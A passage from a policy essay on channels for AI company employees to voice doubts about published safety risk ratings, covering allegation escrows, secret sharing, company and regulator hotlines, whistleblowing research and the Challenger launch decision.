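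Psst received roughly 100 requests for help in its first year, including submissions from 55 people through a test version of the safe, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson said the system had found at least one match but that more people needed to know about the matching feature. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer immediately. So far, the evidence that technology workers want free legal advice is much stronger than the evidence that they will leave a statement in escrow and wait for a match.

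Matching is hard because few deposits are about the same employer and the same issue. If the 55 people worked for 20 employers, there would be fewer than three per employer on average, and their concerns could range from chatbots to copyright. An escrow for one company's published risk rating would avoid much of this problem, because every depositor would be responding to the same sentence. A general label such as "AI safety" would be too broad, because it could match someone worried about biological weapons with someone worried about rude chatbots.

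Psst accepts concerns that don't involve a crime. According to AIWI's *Psst*, Psst has handled many disclosures about conduct that may have been legal but that the public or a regulator should know about. It does not accept large collections of documents, and cases involving classified information are a poor fit.

### Escrows with no single trusted holder

An employee has to trust an ordinary holder not to read the statement early, leak it or give in to pressure from the company. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* points out that a match is impossible unless other victims trust the holder too. The paper proposes dividing the job among several organisations with independent interests, so that only a majority of them acting together could open a statement early.

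Many such systems use secret sharing, which splits a secret among several holders. If the secret is 42, for example, it can be stored as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, such as y = 42 + 7x. One holder gets the point (1, 49) and another gets (2, 56). Together they can draw the line and read off 42. Either point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because a line through it could cross the axis at any height. Real systems use arithmetic with very large numbers, and a curve with more bends if more holders must cooperate.

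Callisto uses secret sharing across reports. Its counsellors cannot read a report until more than one person has named the same suspect, according to Cybernetica's *The Search for Killer Apps in Secure Computation*. In effect, each report supplies one point, and the points from two reports about the same suspect are enough to unlock both reports.

Engineers at Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab built a prototype for Psst that splits each report among servers instead. Trapp explains in *Selfhood in the Shadows* that the employee's device encrypts the report so that only the chosen recipient, such as a lawyer, can read it. The device then splits the encrypted report into fragments and sends them to servers run by different organisations. Once enough reports about the same company and issue have arrived, the servers send their fragments to the recipient, who reassembles and decrypts the reports.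 If the organisations combined their fragments early, they would still have only encrypted text.

The lab also looked for ways to prove that a depositor works at a company without revealing their name. In one method, the software generates a random shopping list, which the employee emails from a work account to a personal one. The company's mail server adds a digital signature to outgoing mail. The employee uploads the message, and the software checks the signature and the list. The email looks like an ordinary shopping list to anyone monitoring the company's mail, but the company could trace the sender if it later obtained the list.

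These designs are not yet a safe substitute for a careful holder. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that in August 2025 Psst's staff still did the matching themselves while an automated version was in development. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* proposed another design, but a later paper announced by IACR (2023), an association of cryptographers, identified attacks on it that could leak sensitive information. An employee cannot judge such a system from its developers' promises alone and should look for independent security reviews.

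### Asking experts without revealing the facts

An employee who is unsure whether a doubt is reasonable may want advice before depositing a statement. AIWI's *Third Opinion* describes a free service for this. The employee anonymously submits a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify the company. AIWI helps refine the question, finds independent experts who agree to keep it confidential, and relays their answers and any follow-up questions. AIWI deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

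In AIWI's example, Tom works at an AI company that doesn't publish its model evaluations. His first question is, "Should my lab publish their model evals?" With AIWI's help, he instead asks when companies should publish such results, what the decision should depend on, and what leading companies have publicly done. The experts answer without learning about Tom's employer, and he applies their advice to what he knows.

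AIWI tells people to consider whether a knowledgeable colleague who read the question could work out where it came from. This is a good test, but a question that passes it may be too general to get a useful answer. If Tom's concern depended on one unusual experiment, experts could not assess it without details that might identify the company. Answers can also take several weeks. Third Opinion is therefore more useful for learning what good practice looks like than for deciding what to do about a danger this week.

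The service gives the employee information but sends no signal to the public. It could still make a later signal more believable by leading employees to drop weak concerns and take strong ones further.

### False deposits and dangerous delays

A few hostile employees could conspire to trigger a release by depositing false doubts. The holder can limit this by verifying employment, accepting one deposit per person and setting the threshold well above the number of people likely to conspire. Ayres and Unkovic also want the holder to be able to reject statements made in bad faith, but that is hard when a statement contains only an opinion, because there are no facts to check. Trapp argues that lawyers or journalists will filter out false reports later, but such filtering also works better for allegations than for opinions.

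A manager could use false deposits to expose a real doubter. If the threshold is five and the manager arranges four deposits, the next employee to join will trigger a release, and theirs will be the only name the manager didn't arrange. Releasing only the total number of deposits, on fixed dates, removes most of this danger. A total is also easier to dismiss than a statement with five signatures, so employees willing to be named could say so separately.

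The delay is a more serious problem, because a model could cause harm while four people's statements are held until a fifth person submits one. Most of those four people might have said nothing without the escrow, but it delays the warning from anyone who would have gone directly to a manager. The holder should tell depositors at the outset not to use the escrow for urgent dangers. After 30 days without a release, it should also ask them whether they want to report alone, if it can contact them safely.

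Managers may also start to take a concern seriously only if it meets the threshold. Ayres and Unkovic worry that where an escrow exists, authorities might discount a complaint because only one person has made it. A company should therefore promise to consider each person's concern on its merits, whether or not the escrow's threshold has been met.

A late release can be unfair to the company too. Its managers may have forgotten why they chose a rating, while the doubters have a written record from the time. Ayres and Unkovic suggest letting the accused deposit their own account. Managers could similarly seal their reasons for a rating when they publish it, and the escrow holder could release both accounts together.

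### Subpoenas, secrets and privilege

A court can order a holder to produce documents. TIME noted that a lawyer has the key to Psst's encrypted safe, so an opponent could sue to obtain it. A holder that cannot decrypt a statement has less to hand over, and distributing the fragments among organisations in several countries would make a lawsuit slower and more expensive. A court could also order a known depositor to reveal the statement.

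Depositing company secrets may breach confidentiality, because the holder is not authorised to have them. The employee could argue that nobody learns anything from a sealed, encrypted file, but no court seems to have decided this, and copying the material may already have broken a contract. The federal immunity for confidential disclosures to lawyers covers only reports of suspected violations of law. Hush Line's *Submit a message to Jennifer Gibson*, the contact page for Psst's legal director, advises people not to take confidential information from work before talking to a lawyer.

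Having a lawyer hold the statement can help protect it, but less than employees might hope. Psst tells people who use its safe that legal privilege protects them. In US law, attorney–client privilege generally covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. An employee who asks a lawyer, "Can I safely say this?" has a good claim to privilege, even before formally becoming a client. Someone who uses a lawyer only to store a statement and later publish it has a much weaker claim, because they are not seeking advice and don't intend the statement to stay confidential. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so an employee may still have to testify about what they saw.

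Matching creates further difficulties when a lawyer holds the statements. Sharing one depositor's statement with another may forfeit the privilege unless the two have a common legal interest. In *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016), New York's highest court limited that exception to cases where the parties are in litigation or reasonably expect it. The lawyer may also owe duties to clients who want different things, such as one who wants to publish and another who wants to wait. For this reason, Ayres and Unkovic would give the holder limited contractual duties instead of making it every depositor's agent. An employee could still get legal advice by consulting a lawyer before depositing an opinion with a separate, neutral holder.

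### A deposit that contains only a judgement

The following draft is for a company that has publicly rated the risk of sabotage by its released models as "low". About 200 employees can read the full risk report, and the holder has separately confirmed that the depositor is one of them.

> I have read the full version of the company's latest published risk report. In my judgement, the "low" rating for sabotage by released models is too low. Please count this statement on 1 March, 1 June, 1 September and 1 December. If at least 20 eligible employees have made this statement by one of those dates, publish the total and the number of eligible employees. Do not publish my name or pass this statement to anyone else. If the company changes the rating, or if a year passes without you publishing the total, delete this statement.

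The draft leaves out reasons, tests and unreleased models. The quarterly dates make it harder to connect a release with one recent experiment. A strict contract could still forbid the deposit without the company's consent.

The depositor cannot withdraw the statement early. Ayres and Unkovic slightly favour this rule for the first year or two, partly because it stops people from making a deposit just to see whether it triggers a release. But an honest researcher may change their mind about a risk rating as new evidence arrives, while someone who remembers being harassed is less likely to change their account. The holder could therefore let depositors withdraw during the week before each count, without telling them how many other statements remain.

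## Company and regulator hotlines

A hotline passes on one person's concern immediately, whereas a statement in escrow may wait months for others to match it. But someone must decide whether the concern deserves attention, and most hotlines exist to receive reports of wrongdoing. An employee who thinks only that a published rating of "low" should be "moderate" can submit that opinion in a minute, but it is unlikely to be pursued on its own.

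### From report to reply

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the procedure in unusual detail. A report of misconduct goes through these steps:

1. The employee submits a report to the company's Integrity Line, in writing or by voice, with or without a name. OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days.
2. The company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team such as Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
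3. If the report contains a credible allegation, that team investigates. OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague.
4. The investigator collects documents, interviews people and can send the reporter follow-up questions through the line.
5. The investigator tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy, and agrees the outcome with the appropriate manager.
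6. The company updates the reporter within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

OpenAI handles concerns about AI safety differently, through a process it does not consider a formal investigation. The Compliance team consults specialists and checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It may escalate the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It may also conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have already considered. The employee is told when the review is over, but this part of the policy sets no deadline.

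The hotline's software can hide a reporter's name, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. But the report itself and the answers to follow-up questions may still identify them. If 200 people have read a risk report and each yes-or-no question about the reporter's job halves the remaining group, three answers narrow it to 25 people and five to about six. A reporter should answer questions about the evidence but decline those about their team, seniority or location.

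### What a doubt needs to get further

A doubt without specifics usually stops at the third step because it gives an investigator nothing to check. On OpenAI's safety route, it would probably stop when Compliance found that qualified people had chosen the rating after discussing the evidence. The employee could get further by questioning how those people reached the decision. For example, Compliance can check dates to test the claim that "the committee approved the rating before the last round of tests was finished", which bears directly on whether the committee had enough information.

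A regulator needs to know which public claim the employee doubts and where it appeared. It also needs a reason to suspect a breach or a specific danger, and a description of the records that would settle the matter. The employee does not have to supply those records. For example, an evaluator who knows that a California company left out an unfavourable result could write:

> On 3 November the company published a risk report that rates sabotage by its released models as "low". I have read the full version. I believe the published statement is misleading because the company knew of a test result that suggested a higher risk and omitted it. Please request the results of all sabotage tests run between 1 August and 31 October, the drafts of the report's sabotage section, and the internal reviewers' written comments. I can answer questions through this inbox.

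A report that names the relevant records reveals that an unfavourable result exists, so it is a disclosure and not just a signal. But the technical details stay inside the company until an authority demands them, which limits the damage if someone at the authority leaks the report. Naming the records precisely also helps because a company can respond to a broad request by burying the important document among thousands of others.

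An evaluator who doesn't know of any omission can still tell a hotline which safety claim they doubt and which records to check. The weakest part of the report will be the reason for suspicion, because "I read the same results differently" describes only a disagreement. A regulator with its own specialists might read the files anyway, but one that mainly looks for violations will probably close the case.

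### Which companies publish their policies

The most detailed comparison of company channels is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It scores nine developers' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using evidence collected up to 3 June.

| Company | Published policy? | Who handles AI safety reports | Score |
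|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety policy; its general whistleblowing policy is internal | The officer responsible for the safety policy | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Not public | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Compliance | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | Under a planned procedure, a governance team, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk | 4.7 |
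| xAI | No | Not public | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No, only a code of ethics | A compliance officer, for breaches of law or company rules | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No | Not public | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai | No | Not public | 0.0 |

The small differences between the top scores mean little. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes such a channel. Full marks on this point would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6 and nearly close the gap with Anthropic. Google's score is harder to interpret because it relies heavily on the company's survey answers, which outsiders cannot compare with the policy itself. xAI also keeps its policy private, according to its answers in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025).

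In answer to a survey question about safety claims, Anthropic and Meta said their policies explicitly cover misleading communications about AI capabilities and gaps between public claims and internal practice. OpenAI did not select that option, but it selected credible safety concerns that involve no specific policy violation. An OpenAI employee can therefore report a doubt about a rating as a safety concern, but can be less sure that the policy covers a complaint about how the company presented the rating to the public.

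Reports from Anthropic staff go through software from NAVEX, a hotline provider, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The same officer judged in 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of a capability threshold. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to the company's president, but an employee who only disagrees with the officer's judgement would send the objection to the officer. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 to add reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Asking informally could suit an employee who is unsure whether a doubt warrants a report.

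Neither published policy guarantees that a doubt will reach the board, although SB 53 requires large developers to share reports from their anonymous internal channel with directors every quarter. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that OpenAI's policy does not mention this duty or the monthly updates that the law requires for people who file reports. The policy also describes no way to appeal, for example to the Safety and Security Committee. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do these things in practice, and praises it for apparently opening the anonymous line to all staff, not just those the law covers.

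No company on the index publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these lines works. More than half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published such figures, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges developers to do the same. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, responded to the campaign with a letter demanding that AIWI stop.

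AIWI's interviews suggest that many insiders do not know about or understand their employer's internal whistleblowing system. One former employee said managers were automatically told when someone took training on it. If that is true, people at that company cannot learn how to use the hotline without revealing their interest in it.

AIWI also warns that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But about 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers had also reported internally first, so most retaliation would fall on internal reporters even if both routes were equally risky. The gap between the two figures may reflect extra danger in reporting internally, though they describe different groups of people. A company also can't retaliate against someone for a secret report to a regulator that it never discovers.

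### The EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office opened a channel for AI insiders in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the case and answer questions without giving their names. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies among those eligible.

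AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the EU AI Office's channel the world's first specialised AI whistleblowing channel. Three designated staff members receive all reports and need the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The office commits to confirming receipt within seven days and reporting the results of its investigation within three months, or six in some cases. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so it is not a neutral source, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice.

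The channel is more open to doubts than most. The Commission invited reports of possible breaches of the AI Act and of other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust. Reports do not require proof, and Commission staff can advise on whether the channel is appropriate. People in the United States can use it too, though without EU protection from retaliation. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand documents from model providers, so it can act on a report that names specific records.

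Anyone without a professional connection to a provider must use a different route. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* distinguishes the whistleblower tool from a general complaints form and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. The general form is unsuitable for raising a doubt anonymously because, under the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, complainants must identify themselves and describe the alleged infringement in detail. The Commission does not appear to have published how many reports the whistleblower tool has received, or any outcomes.

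### California and the SEC

OpenAI's policy points staff to the California Attorney General's whistleblower hotline for breaches of SB 53 and potentially catastrophic safety issues. The hotline existed long before SB 53 and takes reports about violations of any state or federal statute. Under section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority and keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. The section does not require the person who reads the report to understand AI, so the reporter should explain in plain language why the named records matter.

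Under SB 53, the state's Office of Emergency Services also receives reports of critical safety incidents from developers and members of the public. An employee can use this route if a model has already caused a qualifying incident, but not to dispute a forecast. Neither authority seems to have published figures on AI reports, and their first annual summaries are not due until 2027.

The SEC publishes much more about its programme. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the agency received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 people, or about one award for every 530 tips. This ratio does not show how many tips were useful, because awards often come years after the tip and only when penalties exceed $1 million. The total is also misleading, because the SEC's annual report attributed more than 14,000 of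 the tips to two people.

Beri and Baker relay the criticism that only 30 to 50 employees handle these tips, which would mean 500 to 830 tips per employee per year. Other SEC staff also help screen them, so the workload is probably lighter. Even so, a one-sentence doubt about a risk rating would compete for attention with thousands of reports that name a transaction, a date and a sum of money.

A tip to the SEC must also concern securities law, so an employee would have to argue that the safety claim misled investors. Anyone who wants to stay anonymous and remain eligible for an award must submit the tip through a lawyer. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the SEC's award programme, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. Other laws may protect someone who told only a manager.

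### Thirty whistleblowers

To advise on the design of a whistleblower office for AI, Beri and Baker studied how earlier whistleblowers behaved. They randomly sampled 30 cases from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. Where the evidence was unclear they gave a range, so many of their results have a lower and an upper figure.

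Half of the whistleblowers first reported to someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their final report to an outsider. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%. Fear of retaliation discouraged reporting in 43% of cases, and doubt that anyone would act did so in at least 40%. A hotline that protects people from retaliation but never tells them what was done about their reports would therefore remove only one of these deterrents.

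Only four of the 30 people sought anonymity. Beri and Baker attribute this partly to the distress many of them felt, and partly to the sample, since anonymous cases are less likely to become famous. The sample also includes only people who succeeded in drawing attention to their concerns. With 30 cases, chance could move a figure of 57% by about 18 percentage points in either direction.

The study's main limitation for doubts about safety claims is that at least 90% of the people in it knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. They were reporting something they had found, while an evaluator who disputes a risk rating may have found nothing improper. The study is therefore more useful for deciding how to protect an evaluator than for deciding how an office should judge the evaluator's opinion.

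Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They would pay whistleblowers a large share of any penalty and set penalties high enough to outweigh the gains from breaking the law. They would also ban retaliation, offer witness protection after threats of violence, accept anonymous tips and secure the computers of the office that receives them. The office would need enough staff and money to process tips, and would have to make itself known and trusted. It could also include a body that advises people on whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. The advice body would help staff with doubts most, since many of them are unsure whether they have reasonable cause.

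### A hotline for concerns short of lawbreaking

Several people have proposed channels that staff could use without suspecting a violation. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked companies to create an anonymous process for raising risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. That year, the law professor Kevin Frazier argued in *MIT Technology Review* for an AI safety hotline, where insiders could discuss a concern with experts before deciding whether to make a formal report. AIWI reports demand for something similar. One anonymous insider told it that a dedicated channel would be valuable if staff could be certain they were authorised to share information through it.

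A hotline that accepted any serious safety concern could take reports of dangers that lawmakers had not listed in advance. Laws against a particular danger usually come after people have understood it, and the first people to understand a new AI danger may work for the company that created it. Iskander Haykel of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told Transformer that even a broad category such as public health might not clearly cover emerging risks like AI persuasion.

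Limiting the hotline to people with access to the evidence could keep it from filling up with complaints about ordinary decisions. Suppose five companies each have 200 such employees, and 5% of them raise a doubt each year. Two specialists could handle the resulting 50 reports if each report took one of them two weeks. A hotline open to every AI user could easily receive as many tips as the SEC does.

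It is harder to decide what the hotline should do with the doubts it receives. The public learns nothing if the hotline only gives advice, but if it can demand records, companies will reasonably want the legal safeguards that come with an investigation. As a middle course, the hotline could send the company a question about a published claim, without repeating the employee's words, and require a written answer. Any informed reader might ask, "Which results did you weigh against the 'low' rating, and who reviewed them?", so the question does little to identify the employee who prompted it. If the hotline sends every developer the same standard questions on fixed dates, it can add one prompted by an employee's doubt without revealing that anyone complained.

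Who runs the hotline matters too. A company can answer such questions quickly but has an interest in the result. In October 2026, Koch argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that recent dismissals at OpenAI exposed the risks of that approach. A government office could compel answers, and staff could lawfully give it more kinds of confidential information. An independent nonprofit might win more trust from staff but could not force a company to reply. The EU AI Office comes closest to combining expertise with legal powers, and its experience would be the best guide for an American version if it published its results.

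### Do hotlines and rewards work?

The largest study of company hotlines is by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), who analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. Their data came from NAVEX, the firm whose software Anthropic uses. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and paid less for them. In earlier results from the same project, summarised in 2018, heavier hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

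These findings contradict the common assumption that a busy hotline indicates a bad company. Few reports should not reassure managers, because staff may distrust the line. But the study was not an experiment, and companies that listen to their employees may both receive more reports and break fewer laws. If so, adding a hotline to a company that does not listen would achieve much less.

Investigators often learn of fraud from tips. For its 2024 report, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked members to describe the largest case each had recently investigated. Tips had exposed 43% of the 1,921 frauds, and just over half of those tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed about 22% of the frauds. In 2010, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who had revealed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees had revealed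 17%. Both figures exclude frauds that nobody discovered.

AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies. A third of those that had lost money through misconduct said their reporting channels had uncovered more than 80% of the losses. This evidence is weaker because EQS sells hotline software and the companies estimated the losses themselves.

The evidence that rewards increase reporting is fairly good. Dyck and his colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare companies do much of their business with the government, and people who expose fraud against the government can sue under the False Claims Act and keep part of the money recovered. Healthcare may differ in other ways, but a 2021 study by Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos partly avoided this problem by comparing courts whose rulings made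 such rewards easier or harder to win. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and a larger share of them were settled, which suggests the extra cases were not mostly baseless.

A reward could also discourage people who want to act on principle. At least 87% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a moral motive, and a research review they cite found conflicting experimental evidence on whether money weakens such motives. They conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks. They also argue that many false tips do not weaken the law as long as false tips rarely lead to penalties, though someone must still read them all.

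### Why fraud is a poor guide to future risk

A fraud report is about something that has already happened, so an investigator can compare an invoice with a bank statement, and a court eventually decides who was right. No document shows whether the risk of a catastrophe next year is "low" or "moderate", and even a year without a catastrophe would be little evidence for one over the other.

This makes an investigation less informative. Suppose 30% of reports are right, whether they allege fraud or question a risk rating. Fraud investigators might confirm 80% of the right reports and 5% of the wrong ones. A report they confirm then has an 87% chance of being right. Because the evidence on risk ratings is ambiguous, experts reviewing those doubts might support 60% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A doubt they support then has only a 46% chance of being right, even if the hotline follows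 the same steps as it does for fraud.

The measures of success do not carry over to AI safety either. Stubben and Welch could count fines and lawsuits because companies face them often, but AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to compare how often they happen at companies with busy and quiet hotlines. Fraud hotline staff also learn from outcomes which kinds of tip tend to be true, while staff who review safety doubts may wait years for useful feedback.

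Whistleblower rewards depend on penalties, so someone whose doubt reveals no violation gets nothing. Even when there is a violation, the reward may be too small. If California paid whistleblowers 30% of its maximum $1 million fine for breaking SB 53's transparency rules, the employee would receive $300,000, possibly far less than the value of the shares they put at risk. Rewarding people whenever a company raised its risk rating would cover honest disagreements, but it would also pay staff to exaggerate danger and push for a higher rating.

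The fraud research applies best to narrower reports alleging that a company hid a test result or described a safeguard it had not built. An investigator can settle such claims by reading records, much as in a fraud case. An evaluator with both a factual complaint and a broader disagreement with the rating should therefore put them in separate reports. Otherwise, the hotline's staff may treat the whole submission as a difference of opinion and never request the records.

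## Which warnings managers acted on in other fields

A hotline can deliver a doubt to the right person without changing anything. People often confuse three outcomes of a warning. Managers have heard it if those with the power to decide know what it says. They have answered it if they reply to its substance. It has changed the decision if they do something they would not otherwise have done. A company whose managers only hear warnings can truthfully say that it listens to its staff. Evidence on what leads managers to answer warnings or change their decisions comes mostly from accounting, engineering, diplomacy and aviation.

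### Anonymous and named allegations

For several years the best-known evidence on anonymity was an experiment that has since been retracted. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) reported that 83 audit committee members, the directors who oversee a company's accounts, found an allegation of accounting fraud less credible, and gave fewer resources to investigating it, when it came through an anonymous channel. The journal retracted the article in 2015 because Hunton, who had generated the data, did not supply evidence that they were valid. According to *Statement from Provost Michael J. Page*, an investigation at Bentley, his former university, had found that he falsified data in two papers, acting alone. Rose asked for the retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction*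 (2015). The finding might still be true, but this experiment no longer supports it.

Two other experiments also found that anonymous reports were considered less credible, but they differed on whether this affected follow-up. Guthrie (2008), in *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*, gave an adapted version of the same case to 94 heads and deputy heads of internal audit. They found the anonymous report less credible but did not allocate significantly less to investigating it. Their comments suggest they deliberately set aside their opinion of the report. By contrast, Kaplan, Lanier and colleagues (2020), in *External investigators’ follow-up intentions when whistleblowers report healthcare fraud*, found that experienced investigators believed a named report more and were more inclined to follow it up.

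Recipients are also sceptical of reports that reflect badly on them. In Guthrie, Norman and Rose's *Chief Audit Executives’ Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012), 79 audit executives found reports less credible when they blamed serious weaknesses in internal controls, for which the executives bore some responsibility. Yet they devoted more resources to investigating those reports. An officer who approved a risk rating may also be unconvinced by doubts about it, so a strict duty to investigate may matter more than the officer's first impression.

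*The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility* (Young, Courtney and colleagues, 2020) tested whether two-way communication could offset any credibility whistleblowers lose by staying anonymous. Investigators read simulated exchanges with an employee who alleged fraud. They rated anonymous employees less credible than named ones when communication was one-way, but the difference was not statistically significant when it was two-way.

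In a version of the experiment with 301 professionals, mostly in accounting and compliance, anonymous employees scored about 72 out of 100 for credibility and named ones about 79, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Investigators could spend up to $100,000, and they allocated almost the same amount to both groups' reports, about $60,400 for anonymous employees and $60,900 for named ones. Leaving out half the details made a larger difference, lowering the average amount from about $65,000 to about $58,000. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to express a doubt without giving the facts behind it.

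Staying in touch may help anonymous employees. One who gave half the details and then ignored a question scored 65. One who replied only to say that they could disclose no more scored 72, close to the 74 for one who supplied the rest. Each group had only about 30 participants, so chance could explain the difference. Conversation did not clearly close the gap with named employees, who scored about 79 after a single message, because the comparison was too small to rule out a real difference of several points.

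An intermediary might be more persuasive than the employee. *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than two million internal reports at listed US companies and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on secondhand reports than firsthand ones. Follow-up experiments suggest that managers suspect firsthand reporters of self-interest, but assume that people pass on only legitimate concerns. A respected outsider who relays doubts from AI staff could benefit from the same assumption, although most of the reports in the study probably described incidents rather than disagreements over risk.

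### Whose advice people take

Psychologists measure the influence of advice by asking someone to estimate a number, showing them another person's estimate and letting them revise their own. The weight they give the advice is

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Across 129 sets of data with 17,296 participants, people gave advice an average weight of 39%, which is like first estimating 100, hearing 200 and settling on 139. If both people are equally well informed and make independent errors, a weight of 50% would usually be more accurate. The weight was 48% when participants had reason to think the advice was good, 37% when they knew nothing particular about the adviser, and 32% when they had reason to think the advice was poor. A survey of AI staff should therefore have more influence if it confirms that respondents have read the full risk report.

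Powerful people take less advice. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) describes a survey in which 208 professionals rated their own power at work, and their colleagues rated how much these professionals considered others' opinions. A one-standard-deviation increase in power went with 0.12 standard deviations less advice-taking in the survey, and 0.32 less in an estimation task with 63 students. Both findings are correlations, but the results were similar when the researchers manipulated power in experiments. Power apparently reduces advice-taking by making people more confident in their first judgement.

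An adviser's confidence can be more persuasive than accuracy, as Sah, Moore and MacCoun found in *Cheap talk and credibility* (2013). They asked 377 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from photographs with an adviser's help. When participants never learned whether the adviser was right, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards a hesitant one's. When they received free feedback, the adviser's accuracy determined how far they moved, and confidence made no significant difference. When they had to pay for feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought any, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one.

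Managers who judge the risk of a catastrophe get almost no such feedback. An evaluator who honestly says "perhaps one in ten" may therefore lose an argument to a colleague who is certain that the model is safe. A record of shorter-term forecasts, such as one from an internal betting market, would give managers another way to decide whom to trust.

Additional doubters may influence managers less than they should. The average of three independent estimates has about 58% of the typical error of one. But when 172 online participants guessed people's ages in *Lay statistics and advice taking* (2019), it made only a small difference whether the advice was one person's guess or the average of three people's. Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world* describes a related mistake, in which people undervalue independent opinions that conflict and overvalue agreement among people who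 share sources. Managers could make this mistake by giving too much weight to five colleagues' endorsements of a rating when all five read the same summary.

These experiments measure small revisions to guesses, and the participants had little at stake. An executive who delays a model may lose revenue and anger investors, so the percentages do not predict how executives will act.

### The night before the Challenger launch

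The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had argued against launching.

Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and their colleagues feared that the rubber O-rings would respond too slowly in the cold to seal the joint. They expected the O-rings to be about 29°F (−2°C) at launch. On the coldest previous flight, at 53°F (12°C), soot had leaked past a seal, and the engineers considered the damage worse than on warmer flights. Thiokol initially recommended not launching below 53°F.

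Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected to Thiokol's recommendation against launching. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, they said, so temperature did not seem to explain the problem. One of them said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol then asked for a private discussion, in which its general manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend launch without asking the engineers to vote.

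The burden of proof had shifted during the call. NASA's contractors normally had to show that a flight was safe, but Thiokol's vice-president later testified that the company had found itself trying to prove that the booster would fail. Nobody could have proved that. A 10% chance of disaster would have been an excellent reason to wait, but an engineer who estimated that risk would still have expected the launch to succeed.

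The presidential commission that investigated, chaired by former secretary of state William Rogers, called the decision-making process flawed. It found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. NASA's most senior launch officials did not know about the original recommendation or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched had they known all the facts.

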